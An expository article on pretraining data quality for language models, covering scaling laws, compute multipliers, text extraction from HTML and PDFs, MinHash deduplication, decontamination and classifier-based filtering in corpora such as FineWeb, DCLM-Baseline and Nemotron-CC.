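# Pretraining data quality and its part in language-model progress

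## What pretraining data is and what "quality" means

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text, called the pretraining data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many billions) to make the actual text slightly more probable. Any later training, such as fine-tuning on sample conversations or reinforcement learning, is called post-training. It starts from a model that already has most of its knowledge of facts, languages and programming.

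Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A collection of text prepared for training is called a corpus, and corpora have grown fast. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, a former member of Meta's pretraining data team, puts the training corpus at 3 billion tokens for BERT, Google's 2018 model, and 400 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Held puts at about 100 trillion tokens.

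### Loss and compute

At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, and it matters most on text the model was not trained on. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.69 is a perplexity of about 5.4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

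Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 more, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains. So a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

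Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the best-known scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) also compared the rule of six with a full count of operations for six models, and the two never differed by more than about 10 percent.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The DeepMind team wanted to know how to split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

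L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for using a model too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on too little text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

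For Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute on a model a quarter as large. Its size penalty rises to 0.08 and its data penalty falls to 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test the team ran. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter, though developers now often go far past it on purpose because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

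Because the exponent on the data is small, halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens, so anything that made each token more useful would be very valuable.

The formula has no term for what the text contains. D counts a token of spam the same as a token from a physics textbook. The corpus enters only through the fitted constants, which do not rank corpora by quality. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law to runs on C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, and found a floor, E, of about 1.87 instead of 1.69, though part of the gap may arise because the refit forces α and β to be equal. The higher floor means that C4 is harder to predict, which does not make it a worse corpus. A corpus consisting of one cookie notice copied a billion times would have a floor close to zero.

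Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality. Their scaling law also has limits unrelated to quality. It holds for text that the model sees only once, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts much larger ones increasingly badly.

### Compute multipliers

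An experiment can score a corpus even though the law cannot. Suppose a model recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) needs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach a certain score with an old corpus, and the same recipe reaches it in 10¹⁸ FLOPs with a new one. The new corpus then has a compute multiplier of 3. The same unit works for any improvement, so it puts a better web filter and a better architecture on one scale. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. His examples are architecture and hardware efficiency, not data.

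Measured multipliers for corpora fall in the same range. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared FineWeb, an open web corpus, with FineWeb-Edu, the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. It projected that, at sizes beyond those trained, FineWeb would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study at Apple with over 500 models, reported larger multipliers. Selecting web pages that resembled benchmark questions gave a multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong open corpus, and 4.7 over unfiltered pages.

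Two corpora cannot be compared by the loss each gives on its own text, for the reason the cookie notice shows. The experimenter has to choose a common test, and a different test can give a different multiplier. The multiplier also changes with compute if models trained on one corpus improve faster than models trained on the other, so a figure from small models may not hold for large ones.

### Three meanings of quality

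The choice of yardstick is where the word "quality" starts to cause trouble, because people use it for at least three properties.

One meaning of "quality" is cleanliness, or freedom from errors and junk. Held describes most of Common Crawl as "garbage (or worse)", and a reader can tell that a page of broken menu text is bad without running a benchmark. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, describes a classifier along these lines, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and general usefulness.

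Quality can also mean task value, or how much a text helps on the tasks that developers test. The Apple study argues that quality inherently depends on the task, because there is no other way to rank a mathematical proof against a poem or a news article. It adds that most selection methods already target test scores, since researchers try a filter, check the benchmarks and adjust.

The third meaning of quality is fit. A corpus is good in this sense if training on it lowers a model's loss on a chosen reference text, such as Wikipedia or a company's own code. Fit is the easiest of the three to measure on a smooth scale, but it doesn't show whether the reference was a wise choice.

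The three do not always go together. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish documents in OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, from ordinary web pages. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on only the highest-scoring web pages. Stricter filtering improved task value, measured by performance on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But fit, measured by loss on OpenOrca, the text the filter was meant to imitate, improved only at first. As the filter became stricter still, the loss rose, and under the strictest filters it was higher than with no filtering.

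This happens because such a classifier ranks a page by how much more likely the page is under the reference collection than under the ordinary web. Being unlike the web therefore raises a page's score as much as being like the reference does. When the team split another reference collection into ten bands by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the band least like ordinary web text and sharply raised it on the band most like it. In effect, the filter had removed some of the kind of writing it was built to select, and that kind happened to be of little use for the science questions.

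Task value can also differ from cleanliness. *Gaperon* mixed 35 documents of benchmark text with 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with several quality classifiers. From the results, it argues that filtering with the classifier used for DCLM-Baseline would raise the share of leaked test questions in a corpus. A model trained on that corpus would score higher, though the corpus would be no cleaner and the model might be no more capable.

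### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to supply what the Chinchilla formula lacks:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

Q is the quality of the corpus, with a maximum of 1 for fully clean text, and γ sets how strongly the loss depends on Q. When Q = 1, the formula reduces to the old one.

To fit it, they set the quality of C4, Q, to 1, then corrupted a share of its documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They used seven levels of corruption, from none of the documents to half of them, which lowered Q from 1 to 0.5. They trained a small eight-layer model three times at each level on each of three corpus sizes (0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens), for a total of 63 runs. They did another 63 runs for English–German translation, blanking tokens instead of replacing them. Loss rose smoothly as Q fell, and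 γ was about 0.40 for language modeling and 0.17 for translation.

Subramanyam and colleagues take exponents below 1 as a sign that models are robust to moderate corruption. In their language-modeling fit, however, β is also about 0.40, and when the two exponents are equal, Q and D enter the formula only as a product. This suggests that a corpus with half its documents spoiled is worth about as much as the clean half alone. The spoiled documents do little harm, but the model learns almost nothing from them and they use as much compute as clean ones, so removing them would be a multiplier of about 2 for that model. In translation, the half-spoiled corpus is worth about 62 percent of its size, which better supports the claim of robustness.

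Random noise is a fair model of only one kind of poor text. Setting Q = 1 for C4 ignores the junk already in it. Bad web pages are mostly fluent text, such as advertising, boilerplate and confident nonsense, and developers usually have to choose between two readable documents, one of which is more useful for training. The paper sketches a broader measure that would include coverage, repetition and machine-written text, but its experiments vary only noise, which is a crude test of cleanliness. They also use only one model size per task, so they cannot show whether quality matters more or less as models grow.

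Nait Saada and colleagues found direct evidence that noise behaves differently from what quality filters select. They made a series of corpora by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. Models trained on less shuffled text mostly did better, even on the more shuffled text, than models trained on that exact mixture. One would want a scale of quality to behave this way, but corpora graded by a quality classifier showed no such order.

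*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later attempt, starts from the filters instead. The researchers sorted a large web corpus into six bands by classifier score and estimated how much a model learns from each, allowing for repeated text. They fitted the law on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and its predictions were all within 1 percent in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. This approach is much closer to real practice, but its "loss" is converted from accuracy on five benchmarks. The law therefore predicts task value, and changing the benchmarks would presumably change the weights it gives the bands.

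### Two claims

Two claims about data are common among people who train language models. One is that better data has driven more of the progress in these models than better model design has. The other is that data work, which includes finding, cleaning, selecting, writing and testing training text, is undervalued.

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a blog post by an OpenAI researcher, makes an early and blunt version of the claim about progress. After training many generative models, he had noticed that very different designs ended up behaving the same way when given the same dataset and enough training. He concluded that model behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." That may well be right about where training ends up. But a compute multiplier measures how much less compute a model needs to get there, and jbetker himself describes architecture as a means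 of delivering compute efficiently. Two designs could converge on identical behavior even if one needed ten times the compute, and his evidence would not reveal the difference.

A newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggests that better data might account for most of the efficiency gains that people call algorithmic progress, which would make the name a misnomer. Its author is not sure the numbers support this, and a rival explanation is that much of the progress came from a few changes in model design that help more at larger scale. The answer also depends on which kind of "quality" has improved. If it is mainly task value, some of the measured progress is specific to the tests.

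The claim that data work is undervalued is of a different sort, because it compares what the work contributes with the pay, prestige and authorship it brings. It could be true even if model design matters more, as long as the gap in credit is larger than the gap in contribution. Outsiders also see only part of the work and the credit given for it. *Compute Multipliers* (2023), from the same blog as jbetker's post, reports that Amodei counts proprietary multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. A lab that has found a much better way to choose its text has good reason not to publish it, and if it doesn't, the lack of public credit is no evidence of how the lab treats the people who found it.

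## Turning web pages into training text

Common Crawl stores web pages as the HTML a browser receives, which mixes text with menus, scripts and layout instructions. Each release of the archive holds 200 to 400 tebibytes, according to Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb. Suppose one page is a tutorial on compound interest, with a few paragraphs of explanation, a formula, a table of balances, ten lines of JavaScript and the author's email address. The page also has a menu, a cookie notice and links to other articles. To make training text from it, a developer has to extract the tutorial, check its language, decide whether it is worth keeping, remove the personal data and make sure the corpus doesn't contain hundreds of copies of the tutorial.

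*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents this process for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. At the time, developers often treated such details as trade secrets. Newer corpora have outperformed FineWeb, but the paper is still a good guide because the team tested each step separately.

They did this with ablations, experiments that change one thing (here the data) and keep the rest fixed. Every test model had 1.71 billion parameters and the same settings. For each version of the corpus, the team trained two models on different random samples of the text, starting from different random parameters, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They chose benchmarks whose scores varied little between repeated runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance for models this small.

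Tests of filters used about 28 billion tokens. Some tests of deduplication used 350 billion, because a small sample rarely contains more than one copy of a page. If a corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains 100 copies of a page, a random sample of 28 billion tokens will contain 0.14 copies on average, and a sample of 350 billion will contain 1.75.

### From HTML to plain text

Common Crawl also offers text it has already extracted from the HTML, and C4 and several other early corpora started from this text. Penedo and colleagues found that it contained too many menus and other boilerplate. They instead extracted text from the raw HTML with Trafilatura, an open-source program that uses hand-written rules to find the main text of a page. Models trained on its output did clearly better. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that Trafilatura and another program, Resiliparse, each improved its main benchmark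 average by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's text. The two scored about the same, but Resiliparse was eight times faster, so the choice between them seemed to depend on speed.

Despite the equal scores, the choice of extractor made a large difference to which pages survived filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran Trafilatura, Resiliparse and a third program, jusText, on the same pages and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, 61 percent survived with only one. Filters act on the extracted text, so whether a page survives depends partly on what the extractor left in it.

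The team then pooled the text that passed filtering from all three programs, using a slightly looser quality threshold for two of them. This gave 71 percent more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or 58 percent more after another round of deduplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pool scored 47.6 on the main benchmark average, compared with 47.4 for Resiliparse alone. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Loosening the Resiliparse filter enough to yield about as much text lowered the MMLU score further, to 47.4.

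Extractors differ most on tables and code. jusText would probably drop both from the tutorial, because it looks for blocks that resemble full sentences. Trafilatura often keeps code but can strip the line breaks and indentation, and it sometimes loses the contents of table cells. Resiliparse writes tables as plain text with spaces between the cells, and occasionally runs two columns together. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which 20 percent of the text came from pages with data tables. On a test of questions about Wikipedia tables, the models scored 11.9 percent with Resiliparse, 3.7 percent with Trafilatura and 1.6 percent with jusText. A model trained on twice as much text, but without those pages, scored 1.1 percent.

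In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. Their program, MinerU-HTML, strips out styling code and cuts the page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line. The model labels each block "main" or "other", and the program copies the main blocks from the original page, so the model can't invent text. A second stage converts the result to Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for headings, code and tables.

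Running the model on all of Common Crawl's roughly 300 billion pages would cost too much, so the team groups pages built from the same template, runs the model on one page per group and turns the model's decisions into rules for the others. The model reads only 0.4 percent of pages this way.

The table below gives their scores for how closely each program's output matches a version prepared by hand, where 1 is a perfect match.

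| Program | Main text | Code | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Resiliparse scores close to zero for tables here, yet its tables were the most useful for training in Li and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because the score compares table structure, which Resiliparse leaves out even when it keeps every number. Models can evidently learn from the plain version, so text can be useful for training without reproducing the page faithfully.

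MinerU-HTML's lead was also much smaller on an outside collection of extraction tests that compares plain text, where it scored 0.80 and Trafilatura scored 0.78. Ma and colleagues then extracted text from two Common Crawl releases with both programs, applied identical filters and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 62 billion tokens from each. Average scores over 13 benchmarks were 50.8 percent with MinerU-HTML and 49.7 percent with Trafilatura.

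Luck could account for part of that gap. When Li and colleagues repeated runs of a slightly smaller model, scores on their own set of tests had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. But the average may also understate the gain, because none of the 13 benchmarks involves writing code or reading tables, where better extraction should help most.

### Language, rules and personal data

After extraction, a small classifier estimates the probability that the text is in a given language. FineWeb keeps a page if the probability of English is at least 0.65. The tutorial's numbers and code could lower its English score. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), on a corpus made from PDF files, describes a language classifier that struggled with tables and symbol-heavy pages. The team had to set these aside before classifying the rest.

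Hand-written rules then filter documents by their form, using features such as the number of words, the presence of very common words and the amount of repetition. FineWeb takes many of these rules from the corpus that DeepMind built for Gopher. Together with the language check and a blocklist of adult sites, the rules raised benchmark scores and left about 36 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its corpus, Dolma 3, reports that a similar set of rules cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion.

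FineWeb's developers noticed that models trained on C4, a much smaller and older dataset, scored higher than models trained on their own data on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. So they tried C4's filtering rules on their data. The most effective single rule keeps only lines that end in punctuation, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. The other rules together worked slightly better than that rule alone and removed only about 7 percent, so FineWeb uses those.

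One of these rules drops any document that contains a curly bracket, which is a sign of stray program code. It would delete the whole tutorial because of ten lines of JavaScript. Better extraction wouldn't prevent this, since formulas in LaTeX, the standard notation for mathematics, also contain many curly brackets. Hugging Face later said that this rule had removed many pages with code, and was more cautious about using such rules on its PDFs.

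If the tutorial survived, FineWeb would replace the author's email address. It recognizes email addresses and public IP addresses by their format, which takes little compute but misses names, home addresses and medical details. The Olmo team went further with its PDFs. One language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive personal information, and a second identified the type of document. The team then asked whether people normally publish documents of that type. A conference paper can keep its authors' names and employers, but a bank statement with the same details is removed. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs.

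### Finding near-copies with MinHash

Other sites may have copied the tutorial, and Common Crawl may have collected it in release after release. *RefinedGAW* (2026) built a corpus from 26 crawls of German academic websites. Only 111 million of the 786 million texts extracted from the web pages were distinct.

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document and keeps one document per hash. In Dolma 3 this step removed 67 percent of the documents that had passed the rules. But a copy with a different footer has a different hash. To catch near-copies, most developers use a method called MinHash, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 among the models whose data went through it. FineWeb's version has four steps:

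1. Split each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
2. Give every run an effectively random number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number in each document. Across both documents, the smallest number is equally likely to belong to any run. The two documents have the same smallest number only if it belongs to a run they share, so this happens with probability s.
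3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, which gives 112 numbers per document.
4. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.

All 8 numbers in a band agree with probability s^8, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^8. All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14. The probability of a match is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

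At s = 0.75, s^8 is about 0.10, so each band fails with probability 0.90 and all 14 fail with probability 0.23. The method therefore catches 77 percent of such pairs. It catches 92 percent at s = 0.8, 56 percent at s = 0.7 and 5 percent at s = 0.5.

The bands also make the search fast. Checking every pair among a billion documents would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. With bands, a program can instead sort the documents by their numbers in each band and look for matches.

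More hashes give a sharper cutoff. RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, used 450 bands of 20 hashes. By the same formula, a pair at s = 0.6 has a 21 percent chance of matching under FineWeb's settings and less than a 2 percent chance under RefinedWeb's. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues accepted more errors near the threshold to save computation and storage.

FineWeb then links matching documents into clusters and keeps one at random from each. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster even if A and B don't match each other, so a document can be removed even though it differs a good deal from the one kept. Deduplication can also miss near-duplicates. Hugging Face was surprised to find a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records among the top sources in its PDF corpus, and suspects that MinHash failed to match the records because the names in them kept changing.

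MinHash also misses a repeated passage inside otherwise different documents, such as a long legal notice. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes finding these passages with a program that joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Copies of a passage then appear next to each other in the sorted list. RefinedWeb deletes every copy, while Dolma 3 keeps at least one. The step still removed 14 percent of Dolma 3's text.

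### Deduplicating each crawl separately

FineWeb's best-known finding is that removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. The team first deduplicated all 96 releases against one another, starting with the newest. This removed as much as 90 percent of the text in the oldest releases and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

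To find out why, the team compared the 31 billion tokens that the process had kept from a 2013 release with the text it had removed. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained a model on each part. The model trained on the removed text did better. In samples, the researchers found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the text that the process had kept.

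They then deduplicated each release only against itself. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb, which models from the first attempt had not. Lighter ways of removing duplicates across releases, such as keeping one page per web address, all made the results worse.

The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of duplicates, those with hundreds of thousands of copies. A page with fewer than about 100 copies may have stayed online from one crawl to the next, and good pages may be more likely to do that than spam. If so, deleting everything in an old release that also appears in a later one leaves mostly pages that didn't stay online.

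This fits the evidence, but the test sample contained few repeats. A page that appears in all 96 releases would turn up fewer than two times, on average, in a random sample of 350 billion tokens, but a model trained on the whole corpus could be trained on it 96 times. The experiment therefore shows that global deduplication made the mix of pages worse, but it gives little evidence about how much so many repeats would harm a full-size run.

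The Olmo team treats the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, as the FineWeb result suggests, but still deduplicates across all releases. Exact matching, MinHash and passage removal together cut Dolma 3's web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The team then deliberately repeats the documents it rates highly, so how often a page appears in training depends on its quality rather than on how many copies the crawl happened to collect.

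FineWeb's failed attempt was also useful, because it gave the team a better and a worse version of the same 2013 release. They computed over 50 statistics for both versions and turned those that differed most into 16 candidate rules. FineWeb uses three of these rules, which drop documents in which few lines end in punctuation, too much text is in repeated lines, or most lines are very short. Together they removed about 22 percent of tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. After these and the C4 rules, 15 trillion tokens remained.

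### Removing benchmark questions

Web pages also contain questions, and often answers, from the benchmarks developers use to test models. Removing them is called decontamination. The usual method is to search the corpus for long runs of words that also occur in a benchmark. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 with runs of 13 words, but a bug in its filter left some overlaps in.

Deduplication can't find test questions inside longer web pages. If a 2,000-word page contains a 60-word test question, the two have a similarity of about 0.03, so MinHash will almost never match them. Searching for shared runs of words misses paraphrased or translated questions, and it can flag a harmless news article because a reading test quotes it.

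FineWeb's published list of processing steps doesn't include decontamination. This matters for the ablations as well as the final models, because the team chose its rules by benchmark score. A rule could in principle score well because it keeps more pages with leaked benchmark questions, as *Gaperon*'s experiment suggested for one quality classifier.

### Text from PDFs

Only about 0.6 percent of the files in Common Crawl are PDFs, and most open corpora ignored them until 2025. But the PDFs include many scientific papers, government reports and manuals, and they are long. In *RefinedGAW*, PDFs make up 9 percent of the distinct texts and 27 percent of the tokens.

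PDFs are also hard for software to read. A PDF is mostly a list of drawing commands, such as where on the page to put each letter, and often has no information about paragraphs or reading order. Many of Common Crawl's copies are also incomplete, because until April 2025 it cut off every file at 1 megabyte. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of the truncated files again and got 162 million; many of the older links were dead.

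To build FinePDFs, the team then sorted the files into two groups. If a PDF contains usable text, a program called Docling works out the layout and extracts the text on ordinary processors. If it is a scan, a model that reads images transcribes each page, which needs much more expensive chips. On some blank or purely graphic pages, about 0.1 percent of the total, this model wrote fluent paragraphs unrelated to anything on the page, an error that HTML extraction doesn't make. The team found these paragraphs by their typical opening and had another model check the pages. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the finished corpus has 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens.

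Hugging Face tested FinePDFs with 1.67-billion-parameter models trained on 36 billion tokens. On its own, FinePDFs did about as well as a strong mixture of filtered web text, and combining the two beat Nemotron-CC v2, which the team considered the best existing corpus. FinePDFs-Edu, a selection of its more educational documents, beat Nemotron-CC v2 even without web text and did best when mixed with web text. The comparison averages ranks over groups of tests, so it shows which corpora did better but not by how much.

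Deleting every table gave the best benchmark results, but the team noticed that only two of the benchmarks involved tables, so it repaired the broken tables and kept the rest.

Dolma 3 has its own PDF collection, which focuses on academic documents. The Olmo team started with 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million after extraction, deduplication, a check for personal information and a few filtering rules. PDFs supply 13.6 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main training mixture. Olmo 3 differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much the PDFs contributed.

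Other developers have since used PDFs too. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes collecting tens of millions of them and choosing extraction tools to preserve formulas and tables. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) trains a small model for classifying and searching text, and raises the share of FinePDFs-Edu from 4 to 20 percent of tokens as the training passages grow from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

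## Choosing which documents to keep

Rules and deduplication leave a corpus of mostly readable, mostly distinct pages. But a rule that counts short lines can't distinguish a good explanation of compound interest from a sales page for a savings account, so developers use a quality filter, usually a small classifier that scores every document.

To build a quality filter, a developer collects examples of good text, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, scores the whole corpus and keeps the documents with the highest scores. The classifier has to need little computation per document because the corpus is so large. Many developers use fastText, a program that learns a list of numbers for each word and short phrase, averages them over a document and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. It can't follow an argument or detect that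 one is wrong. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors, while a small neural network needs about 6,000 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip.

OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text with a classifier whose examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most current filters follow one of two designs from 2024.

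### DCLM-Baseline

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) set up a contest for building training corpora. Contestants start from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and train with the same model recipe, so differences in scores come from the data. The organizers also built their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline.

DataComp-LM first compared several kinds of filter, using models with 1.4 billion parameters and an average score over 22 tests, on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. With only the earlier cleaning steps, the average was 27.5. It fell to 26.1 when the filter kept the pages that other pages link to most. The average was 28.6 with pages that a language model judged helpful, and 29.0 with pages that a small model found easy to predict. A fastText classifier did best, at 30.2.

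The choice of good examples made a larger difference. The table gives results for fastText filters with 7-billion-parameter models.

| Examples of good text | Share kept | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Mixture like GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
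| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions with answers, most of them written by language models. ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the organizers took its highly rated posts. Guessing gives 25 on MMLU, so the scores in the last column are weak evidence, but the averages are clearly higher for this pair than for Wikipedia. The organizers also had people judge the quality of documents, and found that these judgments helped little in choosing training text.

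DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. The earlier cleaning removed most of the rest, and the classifier then removed nine-tenths of what was left. The organizers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and it scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much compute. MAP-Neo, previously the best model with an open corpus, scored 57 percent and also used more compute. The filter doesn't explain the whole result, because the organizers also added code and mathematics to the corpus and used a richer mixture near the end of training.

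### FineWeb-Edu

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, grade 460,000 pages from FineWeb for educational value from 0 to 5, instead of collecting good examples. They instructed the model to add up points for separate criteria, and to grade with primary and middle school in mind so that it wouldn't favor abstracts of research papers.

Grading 15 trillion tokens this way would have cost far too much. The team therefore used an existing small model to turn each page into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear formula on 410,000 of the graded pages to predict the grade from those numbers. They checked the formula on the other 50,000 and kept every page with a predicted grade of at least 3. The compound-interest tutorial would probably pass. The pages they kept contain about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

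In a test with 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC's science questions. The team chose an educational-score cutoff of 3 rather than a higher one so that models would also do well on tests such as HellaSwag, which need less textbook knowledge.

In *DataComp-LM*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8 percent on MMLU with DCLM-Baseline and 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora differ in extraction, rules and deduplication as well as in their classifiers. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied both classifiers to the same pages and trained 8-billion-parameter models on the results. The scores were 56.0 percent with DCLM's classifier and 55.4 percent with FineWeb-Edu's, so most of the gap between the corpora probably came from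 something other than the classifiers.

### Combining classifiers

Both filters throw away about 90 percent of the text that reaches them, which is a problem for a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens without many repeats. They also throw away different pages. In one Common Crawl release, Su and colleagues found that the classifiers agreed on only 10 percent of the documents that at least one of them rated highly.

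The team at the chip company NVIDIA therefore combined three classifiers. They had two other language models grade the pages that Llama 3 had graded for FineWeb-Edu, trained one classifier on each set of grades, and added DCLM's classifier as the third. Each classifier sorts the corpus into 20 equal bands, and a document goes into the highest band that any of the three gives it. To compare the bands, the team added text from each one to the later training of a partly trained model, then merged the bands into five levels based on the benchmark results.

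The combination rated 25 percent of the text as high quality, compared with 11 percent for DCLM's classifier and 8 percent for FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on the combined selection scored 56.4 percent on MMLU and averaged 59.4 on nine other tests, compared with 56.0 and 58.4 with DCLM's classifier alone. The DCLM model did about as well as guessing on one of the nine, Social IQA, and would have had a slightly higher average than the combination without it. The clear gain is in quantity, since the developer gets more than twice as much text of about the same value.

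Su and colleagues also found that hand-written rules removed 18 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When they applied the rules only to lower-rated pages, the MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5 percent and the average on other tests hardly changed. Nemotron-CC's best-known result, a lead of 5.6 points over DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, comes from a selection that also includes text written by a language model.

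Wang and colleagues focused instead on how to choose good examples, which DCLM's developers had done partly by intuition. For Ultra-FineWeb, they tested each candidate collection by adding it to the last 10 billion tokens of a small model's training and checking whether the model's scores rose. The collections that passed included graded web pages, OpenHermes and ELI5, textbooks, and educational text written by language models. The team trained a fastText classifier on these collections, ran it over the corpus, and used the documents it selected to train a second version of the classifier.

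Models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 42.3 on nine English tests with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu, and 44.8, 45.9 and 45.7 with the first, second and third versions of the new filter. All the filters clearly beat no filter, but the differences among them are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of models this small.

Keeping only the pages that several classifiers all selected raised the average to 46.3. Su and colleagues instead kept every page that at least one classifier selected. Each choice suits the length of training run the team had in mind. A run of 100 billion tokens uses so little of the web that the developer can be very selective, while a run of 15 trillion needs nearly every useful page.

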